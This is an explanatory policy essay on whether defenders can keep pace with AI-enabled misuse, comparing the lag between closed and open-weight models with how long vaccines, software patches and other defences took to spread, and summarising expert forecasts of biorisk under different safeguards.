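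The COVID vaccines were the fastest ever developed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public that December. Some of the delay was procedural. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that nearly a month passed between Pfizer and BioNTech announcing their trial results and a key US meeting on whether to authorize the vaccine. This may be because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. It took until around the end of October 2021 for half the world's people to receive a dose, and in low-income countries the share was still about one in twenty. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021.

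A defence can sometimes work without reaching nearly everyone. An epidemic shrinks once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. This threshold is two-thirds if R is 3 and 90 per cent if R is 10. Few countries have reached 90 per cent with any new vaccine.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts the asymmetry but draws a different conclusion from Amodei's. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he warned that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might each be able to get the information needed to start a pandemic on their own. He thinks a vaccine would come too late even if scientists met the international target of making one in 100 days. He therefore wants protection that works against any germ, such as good protective equipment for essential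 workers and lights that kill germs in the air. Governments could put these in place before anyone knew which disease was coming. The attacker's advantage is largest over defences that start only after a germ is released, so it is partly a result of what governments have chosen to build.

Buying equipment may not be enough to protect a country from an epidemic. Clancy describes a study by Robert Tucker Omberg and Alex Tabarrok that compared countries' scores on a 2019 index of epidemic readiness with how they fared in the Covid-19 pandemic. Almost no part of the index predicted deaths. Countries with more trust between people and more capable governments seem to have done somewhat better, though this result is not robust.

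### How much warning do defenders get?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the lag between the best AI models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do and still have time to prepare.

Toner distinguishes two aims that policymakers often confuse. One is to control whatever model is best at any given time, which is feasible because few companies can afford to train one. The other is to keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from attackers permanently, which gets harder every year as the ability becomes cheaper. Toner compares this second aim to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with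 a large garden.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* argues that nuclear controls took a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that governments could enforce them to some extent only because a bomb depends on enriched uranium. Nothing comparable limits the copying of a published model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that restrictions on AI also block helpful uses and become less feasible as more companies develop advanced AI.

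Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. In late 2024 it estimated the gap at roughly a year. The four-month estimate is an average over general tests, so the gap for a dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. The table compares this estimate with how long some defences have taken to spread.

| What had to spread | Time taken |
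|---|---|
| Abilities of the best closed AI models to open-weight ones | About 4 months |
| Mass attacks on a serious software flaw (median) | 5 days |
| The fix for such a flaw, to half the affected systems | 55 days |
| The fix, to about 92% of affected systems | 1 year |
| COVID vaccine, from published genome to first public dose | 11 months |
| COVID vaccine, from published genome to half the world | About 21 months |

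The software figures come from the 2024 data breach report by Verizon, an American telecoms company, and cover flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Installing even one patch late can do serious harm. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware 59 days before the attack of May 2017, but the attack still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health trusts.

Four months is therefore enough time to fix most of the software at risk if everyone starts at once, but far too little to make and distribute a vaccine. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying their release. In early 2025 she thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had written that its Deep Research tool was close to that point. A four-month lag would have ended that buffer by the summer. The laboratory trial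 of that summer's models found no large effect on novices, so the warning may have been too early.

In 2026 the leading developers restricted access to their strongest cyber tools. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5 to its vetted partners, and OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. This lets the makers of widely used software look for flaws before criminals have equally good tools. But it keeps those tools from honest defenders outside these groups, such as a small hospital's IT staff, who have to wait for someone else's fix. A company that restricts its own model also cannot make its rivals do the same.

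Safeguards on public models cost money too. Amodei says the filters that look for biological-weapons material in Anthropic's models account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. No law requires companies to keep such filters, and he fears that competition will tempt some to remove them.

Toner doesn't claim her approach will be enough. She would not like the world's chances if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

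### What forecasters expect from safeguards

In a 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The estimate fell back to about 0.4 per cent if screening of DNA orders was compulsory and AI developers kept their models closed and hard to trick.

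| Situation | Chance per year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new AI abilities | 0.3% | 3% |
| With them, no added safeguards | 1.5% | 14% |
| With them and the safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

By these estimates, the safeguards remove more than nine-tenths of the added risk. But that depends on capable models staying closed, and the four-month lag suggests they will not stay closed for long. The estimates are also experts' guesses about conditions that did not yet exist, and models became able to match virologists much sooner than most of those experts expected.

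After learning the results of the laboratory trial, most of the forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also said that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would expect the risk of an outbreak to double. So they saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles.

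### Cyber, disease, explosives and guns

Defenders have the best prospects in computer security. They can copy a fix to a million machines for almost nothing, and the largest software companies often get the strongest models first. Amodei also sees some hope that defence could keep up there. The main difficulty is installing the fixes, because hospitals and power companies run old equipment that they cannot easily switch off. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that attackers may gain first, while defenders still find only a small share of their own flaws, so a few bad years would not show that attackers had a permanent advantage.

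Attackers are most likely to pull ahead of defenders in the case of disease. AI may shorten the time before small groups gain a dangerous ability to months, while Covid-19 vaccines took nearly two years to reach half the world. Preventing attacks, by screening DNA orders or restricting what AI models will explain, therefore matters more than responding to them. After prevention, the most promising defences are those that work before anyone identifies the disease. Governments would have to pay for these years ahead, without a disaster to justify the expense.

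Explosives and guns finished spreading long ago. Home-made bombs and semi-automatic guns are more than a century old, so AI adds little that attackers lack. Rules on precursors reduce the supply of the strongest ingredients, and airport checks cover nearly every passenger, but crowds elsewhere remain exposed. Help also tends to come too late. The FBI studied 160 American shootings between 2000 and 2013 in which a gunman was trying to kill people in a populated place. About two-thirds were over before the police arrived, and of the 63 whose length could be established, 44 ended within five minutes. When defences fail against a gun or a bomb, however, the attack usually kills tens of people and very rarely more than a few hundred.

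Small armed drones may change this, because they are new, cheap and still improving. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger swarms to help attackers at first. Defenders might catch up if they could fill the air around a target with drones of their own. A navy might do that for a warship, but no city could afford to do it for every football ground.
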